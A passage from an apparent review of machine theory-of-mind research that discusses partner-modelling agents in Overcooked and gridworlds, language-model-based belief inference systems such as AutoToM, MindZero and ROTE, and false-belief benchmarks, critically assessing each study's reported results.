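Self-driving cars have the same problem at junctions. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes a network that can use one road user's planned path as an extra input when it forecasts another's behaviour. It measures the first road user's influence on the second as the KL divergence between the forecasts with and without that input. For the two cooks, the divergence is 0.08 if the observer advances and 0.92 if it waits, so the forecast without the input is worse when the observer waits, which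 was rare in the recordings. According to *INTERACT* (2026), most trajectory predictors still do not account for the car's own intended behaviour.

Adding the observer's action as an input does not fully solve the problem. If the recorded cooks usually advanced because they could already see the partner stepping back, a network trained on those recordings could wrongly learn that advancing makes partners step back. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that conditioning a model on actions is not enough to identify how the world would respond to an action nobody took. That requires causal assumptions, or data in which the observer tries different actions for reasons unrelated to what the partner is about to do.

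Acting also changes what counts as evidence about the partner. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013) considers a helper that can act on a user's behalf. If the helper puts an onion in the pot, the onion is not evidence of what the user wanted. But the helper must still expect the user's next steps to change, because that step is done. The model therefore allows two explanations for each action, one for the user and one for the helper, and treats only the user's actions as evidence of a plan.

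### A ToMnet that joins the team

*ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) builds a ToMnet into an agent that plays Overcooked, a game in which two players carry onions to pots, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. The kitchen used in the study has a counter in the middle that makes it hard for one player to do everything. Unlike the original ToMnet, this one observes only part of the world.

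A player's profile is a list of reward weights, such as a large reward for serving soup and a penalty for picking up onions. The seven profiles include a cook, a server, a player that follows its teammate around and one that acts at random. The researchers trained policies together for each of the 21 possible pairs of different profiles and recorded 1,000 episodes per pair.

The character embedding now depends on the observer's own profile, ψ_i:

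e_char,i = (1/N_past) Σ_p f_θ(ψ_i, τ_i,p), for p = 1, …, N_past

Each τ_i,p is an earlier episode as the observer saw it. The profile describes what kind of player the observer is, but not which action the observer is considering. It is an input because a teammate may behave differently with a cook than with a server. Like Nguyen and colleagues, Sequeira and colleagues average the episode vectors instead of adding them. From these inputs, the ToMnet predicts the teammate's next action, the sign of each of its reward weights and some statistics of its later behaviour.

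The embeddings then go to a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a realistic sample remains. Here the sample is a plan of the next 64 observations of both players. The observer's most recent observations stay fixed, so the plan has to continue from them. Another network infers which action leads from each planned observation to the next. The agent follows the plan until events differ from it by more than a set amount, then makes a new one. Compared with planning at every step, this required about a third as many plans and earned roughly the same team reward.

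The researchers paired the agent with players trained by reinforcement learning and compared planners that received different information. In one condition the agent had four past episodes with the same kind of teammate. In the other it had none, and computed the character embedding from what it saw during the first 100 steps of the current episode. The table gives the average team reward over 500 episodes, with 20 for each soup served:

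| Information given to the planner | With past episodes | Without past episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond recent observations | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Desired team reward | 11.4 | 10.9 |
| Own profile | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Own profile and ToMnet embeddings | 23.5 | 12.5 |
| Two reinforcement-learning players instead | 42.0 (trained together) | 10.4 (trained separately) |

With past episodes, the embeddings increased the team's reward by about two thirds over the planner that knew only its own profile, though the team still served little more than one soup per episode. Without past episodes, the team scored 12.5, which is not reliably different from the score of the planner with no extra information and is lower than the score with the agent's own profile alone. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the ToMnet's inferences are crucial "especially when no prior information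 is provided" about teammates.

Even the harder condition used the same seven profiles as training, so the teammates were unknown only in that the agent had no past episodes with them. The teammate's policy had also been trained with a player of the agent's profile, so it was already suited to that kind of player.

Failure to recognise the teammate does not fully explain the lost gain, because the average probability that the ToMnet gave to the correct profile rose during the episode, although it never exceeded 0.89. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that the main problem was the recordings, which include only players that were trained together and therefore coordinate predictably. An agent that starts without information coordinates poorly with its teammate, so the pair reaches situations that differ from those in the recordings, and the planner has to continue from there. They propose recording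 randomly matched players and varying the amount of past evidence during training.

The ToMCAT results also show that a plan's success can depend heavily on the partner. Two agents whose planners received only the desired team reward earned 34.6 when they played together, but the same kind of planner earned 11.4 with a reinforcement-learning teammate. The first pair planned at every step, though planning that often made little difference for the main version of ToMCAT. Each planner had probably learned to imitate the best recorded teams, which works only if the other player does the same.

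### Choosing a strategy for a new partner

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use predictions to choose among ready-made strategies instead of planning afresh. Zero-shot coordination means working with an unfamiliar partner without any further training. Their method, TBS, first trains ten pairs of Overcooked players with randomly chosen extra rewards, such as a bonus for picking up plates, so that the pairs develop different habits. It then measures how well players from different pairs work together:

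s(A, B) = (reward of A₁ with B₂ + reward of B₁ with A₂) / (reward of pair A + reward of pair B)

If pairs A and B earn 100 and 80 on their own, and the two mixed teams earn 60 and 30, the similarity is 90/180, or 0.5. An algorithm clusters similar pairs, and the researchers train one cooperating policy for each cluster.

To choose among these policies, TBS predicts the partner's next high-level action, such as putting an onion in a particular pot. It trains one prediction network on each cluster and a general network on all of them. During a game, TBS adds up the KL divergences between each cluster network's predictions and the general network's, and uses the policy of the cluster with the smallest total. It can switch policy at every step. The total does not directly measure which cluster network best predicted the partner's actions, so the choice depends on whether the general network's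 predictions reflect the partner's habits.

Ni and colleagues address part of the feedback problem in how they collect data. They train the prediction networks on games between the training partners and the cooperating policies that will later play with new partners, not on recordings of the original pairs. For the general network, they also match partners with policies trained for other clusters. TBS chooses its first policy at random, so that policy may not match a new partner's cluster. The cluster networks do not train on such mismatches, so their early predictions may be less reliable.

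Ni and colleagues tested TBS in seven kitchens with ten held-out players, trained separately with different random rewards. They compared it mainly with a single policy trained to cooperate with the whole pool. TBS did at least as well as that policy in six of the seven kitchens when players saw the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they saw only part of it. On average, TBS also beat two other methods that select a policy during play. The paper shows the sizes of these gains only in charts.

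TBS's advantage over the single policy grew with the variety of the training partners. When the researchers increased the training pool in the most difficult kitchen from 5 players to 75, both methods did better with 25 held-out players, but TBS improved more. A simpler guessing game suggests why. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals, and each trained pair has its own code. Bob gains a point for a correct guess, loses one for a wrong guess and can decline to answer. Bob sees Alice's number after each of the 16 rounds, so he could learn her code as they play. But a single Bob policy trained with many different Alices tended to settle on one general way of playing instead of learning to adapt.

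TBS may not need to identify its partner's detailed intentions, since it did almost as well when it predicted only the six basic actions, such as moving left, instead of 44 high-level ones. The task was easier because the partners had fixed policies. They reacted to events in the kitchen but did not revise their strategy, so TBS generally did better when it used more of the game as evidence. If the partner were also adapting to TBS, early evidence might reflect a strategy the partner had already abandoned.

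### Learning about a partner from reward alone

ToMCAT and TBS both have networks trained specifically to predict teammates. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary recurrent network would learn about its partner without being trained specifically to predict it. The researchers trained an Overcooked agent only to maximise the team's reward. Its partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and at every step the agent could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do.

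The agent earned more with new partners than either a network without memory or a recurrent network trained with only one partner. It also tended to give partners the job they were faster at. Two of the five speed settings in the tests had also occurred in training. The other three were new, and two of those lay outside the training range.

The researchers then trained linear probes, one-layer decoders, to read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. The probes were most accurate for agents that had trained with many partners and could assign them jobs. Accuracy was considerably lower for agents that had met the same variety of partners but could not influence them. A partner's speed is less useful to an agent that can do nothing about it, so training does less to make the network track it. But part of the difference could come from the agent's memory of its own instructions. If the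 agent usually assigns slow cooks to serving, a probe can predict the partner's speed partly from the remembered assignment.

This influence is also much simpler than the cooks' influence at the gap, because the partner always obeys. The agent has to learn how fast the partner works, but not whether it will cooperate.

### When every agent acts

*Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) introduces SymmToM, a gridworld in which every agent has the same abilities and has to reason about the others. It contains three or four agents and several pieces of information. On each turn, an agent can move one square and say one piece that it knows. All agents see the whole grid, but they hear only their immediate neighbours.

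Agents earn reward by exchanging new information. An agent that has collected every piece can go to its recharge base for a large reward, but it then forgets what it learned from the others. To choose whom to approach and what to say, an agent should keep track of who knows what, including what others may have learned in conversations it could see but not hear.

The researchers compared several kinds of agent trained by reinforcement learning. One had no memory, and another had a general recurrent memory. Three tailored versions kept an explicit table of what each agent knew and differed in how they filled in unheard conversations. For example, one assumed that nothing had been said, and another assumed that each speaker had chosen the piece that the fewest listeners knew. An "oracle" agent received the true table. A hand-written routine, in which everyone meets in the middle and takes turns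 to speak, served as a further comparison. These are some of the average rewards per agent:

| Agents, grid, pieces | Hand-written routine | Oracle | No memory | General memory | Best tailored version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6 × 6, 3 | 39 | 42 | 40 | 39 | 41 |
| 3, 6 × 6, 9 | 58 | 41 | 15 | 18 | 34 |
| 4, 6 × 6, 4 | 60 | 70 | 34 | 30 | 40 |
| 4, 12 × 12, 12 | 99 | 33 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Across all 12 settings, the best tailored version earned 42 per cent more on average than the agent with general memory, so an explicit record of others' knowledge helped. The oracle earned 127 per cent more than the agent without memory. Sclar and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the game requires both memory and theory of mind, but the gap does not separate their effects, because an agent without memory also cannot remember what it has heard itself.

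The hand-written routine beat the oracle whenever there were more pieces than agents, by 92 per cent on average. Complete knowledge of what the other agents knew was not enough, because the oracle still had to learn where to go and what to say. A better observer may not help a team much if the part that chooses actions cannot use its predictions.

Testing these agents for theory of mind was also difficult. The Sally-Anne test works because the experimenter controls everything that happens before the child answers. In SymmToM, several agents act at once, so a move could be a response to any of several events. Agents that train together may also develop private signals, such as a movement with a special meaning. So the researchers controlled all but one agent and arranged situations in which the remaining agent's next move should show what it had remembered or inferred.

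The results are hard to interpret. In one test on the small grid, an agent only had to act on information it had already heard. Most trained versions never succeeded, and neither did the oracle, which had that information in its input, so failing this test does not show that an agent lacked the knowledge. In a test meant to require second-order beliefs, the oracle succeeded 76 per cent of the time and the agent without memory 74 per cent. Sclar and colleagues suggest that the agents were responding to another agent's visible movement, which would let them pass without working out what anyone believed.

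## Language models and self-models as the source of assumptions about agents

The ToMnet learns its assumptions about agents from a simulated population, while in Bayesian inverse planning a researcher writes them down. Several recent systems take these assumptions from a large language model, which has learned from text how people usually behave. ROTE, for example, uses a language model to write short programs that represent agents. Another approach assumes that other agents make decisions in a similar way to the observer.

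### Hypotheses from a language model

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, hand the parts of Bayesian inverse planning that researchers used to write themselves to a language model. Given a story and a question about a character's mind, the system works as follows:

1. The language model extracts the events and chooses which mental variables matter, such as a goal or a belief.
2. It proposes a few possible values for each variable.
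3. It estimates the probabilities that connect them, such as how likely someone with a given belief and goal would be to act as the character did.
4. Bayes' rule combines the estimates into a probability for each answer.

If the answer is still uncertain, AutoToM adds another variable or an earlier event. It scores each version by

U = −H(answer) − α × (number of mental variables)

where H is the entropy of the answer's probabilities and α is the price of a variable. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 0.69, and answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. A variable that produces this change is worth adding if α is below about 0.37. The score measures confidence, not accuracy, so AutoToM would also keep a variable that made it confidently wrong.

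With OpenAI's GPT-4o as its language model, AutoToM averaged 80.9 per cent on five sets of theory-of-mind questions. GPT-4o alone averaged 63.4 per cent, and AutoToM with variables chosen by people averaged 82.7 per cent. The researchers report that the language model sometimes generates irrelevant hypotheses or assigns inaccurate probabilities when several hypotheses are similar. Each question also takes several calls to the language model, which is a problem for an assistant that has to keep up with someone's actions.

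### MindZero: a reward for good explanations

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a small language model to make such inferences in a single pass. This is amortised inference again, but the network's output is a list of explanations in words instead of an embedding. During training, the model receives an agent's moves so far and proposes several mental states m_i, with a probability q_i for each. A planner calculates how probable the moves would have been under each proposal, and the model receives the reward

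R = Σ_i q_i · log[P(actions | m_i) · P(m_i)] − Σ_i q_i · log q_i

Here P(m_i) is the prior probability of the mental state. The last term is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which discourages it from settling on one explanation too early. The same reward can be written as

R = log Σ_i P(actions | m_i) · P(m_i) − KL(q ‖ posterior)

where the posterior is what Bayes' rule gives for the proposed mental states. The first part rises when the model proposes states that explain the moves well. The second part is zero when the model gives them the right probabilities and negative otherwise. Nobody has to tell the model what the agent really wanted.

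Zhang, Lu and colleagues count the ToMnet among the methods that depend on mental-state labels. This is true only of its belief head, since the basic ToMnet, like MindZero, learns from behaviour alone. MindZero adds an explicit statement of the agent's goal. It needs no labels for this because the planner already defines how an agent with each goal would act. The assumptions about agents are therefore in the planner, as in the work of Baker and colleagues.

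### An example with coloured blocks

The gridworld is 10 by 10 squares and contains up to 20 obstacles and eight coloured objects. The agent's goal is to put two particular objects next to each other. It walks to the nearer one, picks it up and carries it to the other.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent starts in column 8, row 3, and moves left, down, down and left. The observer is told that one of the two objects is the purple one and must decide whether the agent will fetch the yellow object or the red one. Red is five squares directly left of the start, and yellow is four squares left and three down.

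Suppose, for illustration, that no obstacles are in the way and that the planner follows a shortest path 85 per cent of the time, choosing evenly between equally good moves. Otherwise it picks one of five moves (the four directions or staying put) at random. The only good move then has a probability of 0.88, each of two good moves has 0.455, and any other move has 0.03. If yellow and red are equally likely at first, the probabilities develop as follows:

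| Move | Probability if fetching yellow | Probability if fetching red | Probability of yellow after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.455 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Down | 0.455 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Down | 0.455 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Left | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.99 |

A good observer should lean towards red after the first move and switch to yellow after the second. It should learn nothing from the fourth move, which suits both goals. A model that gives yellow a probability of 0.99 after four moves gets a reward of −3.14, leaving out the prior, which is the same for both goals. A model that gives each goal 0.5 gets −4.85, and one that gives red 0.99 gets −7.82.

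In the assistance version of the task, a helper uses these probabilities to choose its own moves. It works out which object the agent will probably fetch first and goes for the other one. A wrong guess may force the helper to turn round, and a late one leaves it little time to help.

### How well MindZero did

The researchers tested MindZero on 300 gridworld questions with two possible answers each. They also used MMToM-QA, a set of 600 questions about the goals and beliefs of a person searching for objects in a simulated home. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The small model was Qwen3-VL-4B for the gridworld and Qwen3-4B for the household, both from Alibaba:

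| System | Gridworld | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained for the task | 37.7 | 42.8 |
| AutoToM with the small model | 49.3 | 54.7 |
| MindZero with the small model | 95.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking mode | 50.7 | 73.5 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 83.7 | 60.8 |
| AutoToM with the best large model | 57.3 | 80.2 |

In the gridworld, MindZero scores far higher than every other system except Gemini-3-Pro, and it uses about a hundredth of the computation that AutoToM needs with the same small model. But MindZero was trained on 2,400 questions from the same gridworld, and the other systems were not. The paper also reports a 2.1- to 2.5-fold improvement over the untrained models, but this is less impressive than it sounds because those models scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

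In the household setting, MindZero's best version, trained from Llama-3.2-3B, scored 77.8 per cent, slightly less than AutoToM with Gemini-3-Flash, although MindZero led in other comparisons. A language model with 235 billion parameters replaced the planner in this setting and supplied both the prior over goals and the probability of the actions. It gave a low prior to implausible goals, such as putting an apple in the dishwasher. Without such a prior, the trained model could raise its reward by including every object in the goal, since almost any action would then seem to serve that goal.

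For assistance, the researchers measured

speedup = (time without help / time with help) − 1

If the agent needs 30 steps alone and 24 with a helper, the speedup is 25 per cent. In 20 gridworld episodes, each run with three random seeds, MindZero's two versions achieved speedups of 23.0 and 24.5 per cent. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash achieved none, because their predictions changed so often that the helper kept changing direction. MindZero's instructions included the fact that the agent always fetches the nearer object first, but the instructions for the untrained models did not, which may explain part of the gap.

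The household results are a better comparison with large models. MindZero's best speedup was 19.1 per cent, compared with 17.7 for Gemini-3-Flash. The speedup fell to 10.3 per cent when MindZero proposed only one goal at a time, and to 5.2 without the entropy term, so considering several explanations at once helped a good deal.

All the "humans" in these tests were programs. The gridworld human follows shortest paths, takes a random action 15 per cent of the time and pauses after every step while carrying an object. This behaviour closely matches the assumption behind the reward, and the result does not show how MindZero would perform with an agent that searches, hesitates or follows walls. The gridworld human also sees the whole grid, so MindZero only has to infer goals there, not false beliefs.

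In a separate experiment with real people, twelve students each completed household tasks in the simulated apartment, alone or with different helpers. The average speedup was 19.7 per cent with MindZero, 2.6 per cent with the same small model before training and 23.4 per cent with Gemini-3-Flash. People finished sooner with MindZero than with the untrained model on all four tasks. Four tasks are too few to say how MindZero compares with Gemini-3-Flash, and the students were given their goals rather than choosing them.

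### False beliefs in front of a closed door

Language models that supply assumptions about agents need to get beliefs right as well as goals. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, built a gridworld test called GridToM for models that accept video and text. Each scene has three coloured rooms and two agents, and a typical one runs as follows:

1. The yellow agent watches the white agent enter the red room and close the door.
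2. The yellow agent goes into the green room and either leaves the door open or closes it.
3. The white agent moves from the red room to the purple room.
4. The model has to say which room the yellow agent believes the white agent is in.

If the green door is open, the yellow agent sees the move and the answer is purple. If the door is closed, the answer is red. The test set has 500 items, and twelve people each answered 100 of them for comparison. These are some of the results, in per cent. The last column counts a pair of scenes only if both answers are correct:

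| Judge | Input | Door open (true belief) | Door closed (false belief) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video and text | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o | Video and text | 6.2 | 100 | 6.2 |
| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | Video and text | 16.8 | 100 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Video and text | 26.6 | 97.0 | 23.6 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video-7B | Video and text | 53.2 | 42.8 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | Text only | 14.2 | 100 | 14.2 |
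| Llama-3.3-70B | Text only | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro-32k | Text only | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4o's perfect score on false beliefs is not enough to show that it has a theory of mind. A model that always names the first room the white agent entered would also score 100 per cent with the door closed, but zero with it open, and Llama-3.3-70B got exactly those scores. Li and colleagues suggest that the models rely too much on patterns learned from false-belief stories. LLaVA-Next-Video has a different problem. It must usually give the same answer whether the door is open or closed, because its scores on the two versions add up to nearly 100 and it almost never gets both right.

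Doubao-1.5-Pro-32k's perfect score shows that a language model can do this task from text. The score is weaker evidence that the model can reason about what an agent sees, because the text states whether the yellow agent can see what happens outside the room.

For both LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, Li and colleagues then recorded the output of each attention head, a component that gathers information from other parts of the input. They trained a linear probe on each head to tell correct combinations of viewpoint and belief from incorrect ones. The probes were accurate for many heads from the middle layers onwards. The researchers conclude that the models represent different agents' perspectives internally, even when they give wrong answers.

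For false beliefs, the probes may have detected only whether part of the picture was hidden. The correct examples used video from the yellow agent's limited viewpoint and the incorrect ones used video of the whole scene, so a probe could separate them without any information about beliefs.

The researchers also pushed the outputs of the most informative heads in the direction that the probes associated with correct examples. Qwen2-VL's score on open-door scenes rose from 26.6 to 60.4 per cent, and the rate at which it got both versions right rose from 23.6 to 31.2 per cent. For LLaVA-Next-Video, the rate for both versions rose from 0.8 to 22.0 per cent. The intervention clearly changed the answers, but guessing independently on each scene would get both right 25 per cent of the time, so neither model came close to solving the task.

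### The same problem in two settings

A language model with general assumptions about how minds work should apply them the same way when only the setting changes. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two short written problems.

In ContainerWorld, a character stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The character has beliefs about the contents and likes one or both kinds of fruit. In MovieWorld, the character chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Action and romance replace apples and oranges. Every situation in one world has a counterpart in the other.

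The researchers took the expected answers from a rule-based model of human reasoning. In this model, the character makes the long walk only if it believes that the box holds nothing it likes and the basket does. This happens in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so always predicting the box would be right 85 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's answers matched the full model more closely than this simple rule did. The full model was also the best match for its answers in MovieWorld, though the match was weaker there.

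GPT-4o's answers matched much less closely between the two worlds. Its action predictions in corresponding situations had a correlation of 0.48. When it inferred mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires and 0.39 for both together.

The two worlds pose slightly different problems, since waiting 85 minutes is a different sort of burden from walking 50 steps, so a consistent reasoner could be less certain about the film than about the fruit. But this difference does not explain the results of a third test, which stayed within one world. If GPT-4o infers from an action that the character likes oranges, it should predict the same action when told that the character likes oranges. Its inferences and predictions were often inconsistent in this way. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no unified theory of mind. They did not give people the same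 tests, so it is unclear how consistent people would be.

The study tested only one model, the 13 May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. The researchers expect other models to behave similarly but leave the question open. In the MindZero experiments, results for the newer models GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro differed widely, but these results measure accuracy in one setting, not consistency between two.

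Newer benchmarks have mostly moved to more complicated social scenes. *ToM-SSI* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, 2025) tests models on groups of up to four agents that move and communicate. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026) covers the behaviour of whole groups and reports that leading models do significantly worse than people. Models can do poorly on such scenes for many reasons, so these benchmarks do not replace a test that changes the setting and keeps the logic the same.

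### Using the observer as the model

An observer that can act already has a model of at least one agent, itself. According to simulation theory in psychology, people predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same situation and using their own decision-making, without a separate theory of minds. Cuzzolin's requirement that an observer begin by simulating itself reflects the same idea.

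*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) applies it to a harder version of the usual prediction task. The observer receives the positions of moving dots on a 15-by-15 grid, but no record of actions and no label showing which dot is an agent. It has to find the agent (agency detection) and work out how the agent chooses its moves (policy reconstruction).

The observer starts as a copy of an agent that has learned a game of its own. The copied networks encode the state of the world, predict what each action would lead to and estimate how valuable the resulting state would be. To predict the next state, the observer combines them:

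P(next state) = Σ_a P(a) · P(next state | current state, a)

The observer assigns higher probability to actions that lead to states with higher estimated value. Training adjusts the networks to make these predictions match what happens next. It also penalises large changes from the original weights and predictions that spread probability over many actions. The observer can therefore learn that another agent values different things, while keeping much of what it has already learned about how actions change the world.

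In the experiment, the original agent had learned to collect food. The observer watched another agent that walked to the lower-left edge of the grid and a decoy that moved at random. The decoy is hard to explain as an agent, because no set of values makes its next step predictable. To test what the observer had learned, the researchers let it play the edge game. Over five runs, it did far better than a random walk and nearly as well as the agent it had watched.

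The result shows that the method can work in a simple case, but it is unclear how much the self-model contributed because the researchers do not report a comparison with an observer that started from untrained networks. The decoy was also easy to tell apart from an agent. A ball rolling steadily to the edge would be a harder test of agency detection, because it would be predictable without being an agent.

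### When other agents decide differently

An observer that assumes others decide as it does can be wrong in several ways, and more observation corrects only some of these mistakes. Mistakes about goals are the easiest to correct. An observer that collects food may at first expect another agent to want food too, but seeing that agent take a few steps towards the edge can outweigh the expectation, much as further observation corrects a wrong prior about random agents.

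A more serious problem arises when the observer and the other agent have different information. An observer that sees the whole grid and predicts others' actions by computing what it would do itself will predict that Sally looks in the box, where the marble really is. To avoid this error, it has to run its own decision-making on what Sally has seen, which requires a separate estimate of her knowledge. Kuhn and colleagues avoid the problem because both of their agents see everything.

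The observer may also choose actions differently from the other agent. If the observer always plans the shortest path, it can't easily explain an agent that follows the wall on its right, and it may attribute the detours to an unusual goal. Watching for longer could make it more confident in that mistake. Kuhn and colleagues chose an original agent with the same structure as the one it had to model, and they have not tested how quickly the method gets worse as the two become less alike.

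## Testing the predictions on real people

Papers often conflate three ways an observer can succeed with people: predicting what they do, judging other agents as they would, and helping an artificial agent work with them. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, an observer that makes the same mistakes as people about a maze-walking program models human judgement well but predicts the program poorly. Even an accurate forecast of a cook's next step is of little use to a teammate that cannot act on it.

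The adults in AGENT and in the 2009 study by Baker and colleagues only judged animated agents, so neither study includes any human behaviour for an observer to predict.

### Programs that explain a person's moves

ROTE comes closer to testing a gridworld observer on human behaviour. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, start from the idea that people often follow routines. Someone at a crossing waits for the green light and then goes, and an onlooker can predict this without knowing where the person is heading or what they believe. ROTE therefore searches for a short computer program that would have produced the observed moves. It works in four steps:

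1. A language model receives the record of the moves so far. In some versions it first describes them in words.
2. It writes many Python programs, each a possible explanation. A program takes in the current situation and returns one action, and it can remember a stage of its routine, such as "moving left until the wall".
3. Bayes' rule gives each program a weight according to how well it fits the moves.
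4. ROTE runs the most probable programs from the current situation and averages their predictions by weight.

The weights follow the same rule as in Bayesian inverse planning, with programs in place of goals:

P(program | moves) ∝ P(program) × Π_i P(a_i | o_i, program)

Here o_i is the situation at step i and a_i is the action taken there. Each program predicts a single action. To allow for slips, ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With six possible actions and an ε of 0.1 (an invented value), the predicted action has a probability of 0.9 and the others have 0.02 each. Suppose that "patrol left and right" and "fetch the green block" fit a player's first five moves equally well. If the player then turns round at a wall, as only the patrol program predicts, that move makes the patrol program 45 times as probable as the other.

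Baker and colleagues had to write their planner by hand and list the possible goals. In ROTE, a language model does both, and the programs it writes don't need to include a goal. Predicting many steps ahead also takes far less computation than asking a language model about every step, because ROTE can just run the finished program.

### How well ROTE predicted human players

The human study used Construction, a 10-by-10 gridworld that contains walls and has coloured blocks a player can carry. Jha and colleagues wrote ten scripted agents for it. For example, one patrols the border clockwise, one snakes through the grid row by row, and one carries a green block towards a corner. Ten people performed their own interpretation of each script without seeing the code. Each person made 30 moves per script, for a total of 3,000 moves.

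ROTE saw a player's first 20 steps and predicted the next ten actions. For comparison, the researchers tested AutoToM, which infers goals and beliefs with a language model, and a language model that simply named the next actions. The table gives the percentage of actions that each method predicted correctly over several steps, with the best of three small language models (8 to 16 billion parameters):

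| Method | Scripted agents | People acting out the scripts |
|---|---|---|
| AutoToM | 20.2 | 15.6 |
| Language model asked directly | 34.0 | 17.6 |
| ROTE without a description in words | 47.9 | 30.5 |
| ROTE with a description in words | 52.2 | 32.9 |

Random guessing among the six actions would be right 16.7 per cent of the time, so the two comparison methods did no better than chance on human play. ROTE did clearly better but still got about two thirds of the actions wrong. Its accuracy also fell by more than a third when people, rather than programs, performed the routines. Both columns cover the same ten routines, so the drop comes largely from people straying from the script or interpreting it differently.

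Another 25 people watched a human player's first 20 steps and predicted the next five moves. Jha and colleagues describe ROTE's accuracy on human players as human-level, though they show the human predictors' accuracy only in a chart. These predictors had some advantages over ROTE, since they saw three extra example walks beforehand and had to predict only half as far ahead. ROTE predicted some repetitive routines better, such as moving up and down, while the people were much better at predicting others, such as carrying all the pink blocks to a corner. Averaging over ten tasks hides this difference, and a different choice of tasks could have put either side ahead.

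The researchers also conclude that ROTE predicts people best when its instructions impose moderate structure on the programs, but the evidence is thin. With the main language model, the three levels of structure scored 29.6, 31.0 and 30.4 per cent, each with a standard error of about two points. With another model, the loosest instructions did best.

The comparison omits the simple rule of predicting that a player will repeat their last move. If a patrolling player takes nine steps in each direction, this rule is right 16 times in 18. Jha and colleagues checked whether ROTE's accuracy on scripted agents depended on repetition, and found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with revisited situations and 0.06 with repeated actions. This makes it less likely that ROTE merely copies repetition, but it does not show how much better ROTE is than the simple rule.

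### From scripted agents to people

The study also included a behaviour-cloning network that resembles the ToMnet. It processes pictures of the grid with a convolutional network, runs an LSTM over the sequence and outputs a probability for each action. ROTE predicted human players' actions significantly better than this network did, for the next action (p < 0.05) and over several steps (p < 0.01). The paper shows the network's accuracy only in a chart.

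This comparison appears to test directly whether the network's predictions transfer from simulated agents to people. The researchers generated 1,000 walks by the ten scripted agents, held out 100 and trained the network on the rest. They describe no other training data, although they do not explicitly say that they excluded human games. If they did exclude them, the network had to apply what it learned from programs to people performing the same ten routines. This is a mild form of transfer, because people in ordinary life do not follow scripts from the observer's training set.

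The network is also a weak stand-in for the ToMnet. Like ROTE, it was given only the current walk, so it could not summarise a player's past episodes as the character net does. It trained on about 15,000 walks in total, while most of the original ToMnets trained on 32 million agent samples. Jha and colleagues argue that learned observers stay brittle because they often miss the causes of behaviour. They include in this criticism both the ToMnet and an extension of it by Chuang, Hung and colleagues (2020), which infers social networks from how agents behave towards targets. The poor result with human players is consistent with that view, but a larger network given each player's past episodes might have done better.

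In *Predicting Human Strategies in Simulated Search and Rescue Task* (2020), Jain, Jena and colleagues used recordings of people searching for victims in the video game Minecraft. They had few human recordings, so they trained sequence networks on a varied set of artificial "faux human" rescuers and tested the networks on the human recordings. The networks predicted where a rescuer would go next and which victims they would treat first, and the researchers compared them with human observers. Designing the artificial rescuers to resemble people is a practical way to address the mismatch between training and test populations, but the designers must know in advance how people are likely to search.

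### Judging agents as people judge them

Nguyen and Gonzalez asked whether an observer makes predictions like a person's, using mazes very similar to the ToMnet's. Their observer is a model of human memory. It stores past experiences, called instances, and an instance comes to mind more easily if it is recent or frequent. Leaving out random noise, its activation is

A = ln Σ (t − t′)^(−d)

where t is the present, t′ runs over the times at which the instance occurred, and d is the rate of forgetting, set to 0.5. The probability of retrieving an instance is proportional to exp(A/τ), where τ controls how strongly activation matters. The model values an action by averaging its remembered outcomes, weighted by these probabilities.

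Suppose moving left led to a reward of 1 twice, one and four steps ago, and to a reward of 0 nine steps ago. The sums are 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for the rewarding outcome and 0.33 for the other. With τ = 1, the model retrieves the rewarding outcome with probability 1.5/1.83, or 0.82, so it values the move at 0.82. Ignoring recency would give 0.67. Nguyen and Gonzalez took standard values for forgetting and noise from earlier research instead of fitting them to their participants, which makes any agreement with people more informative.

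The observed agents were reinforcement-learning programs, each with one favourite object among four. The mazes differed in how tempting the wrong objects were. In a simple maze, the favourite was at most one step further away than the nearest other object, and in a complex maze it was at least four steps further. After observing full walks, the model predicted the agent's first move and final object in new mazes with the following accuracy, in per cent:

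| Maze | First move | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 55 | 60 |
| Random | 45 | 53 |
| Complex | 34 | 35 |

Guessing would give 25 per cent in each case, and the margins of error are 8 or 9 points, so the model barely beat chance in complex mazes.

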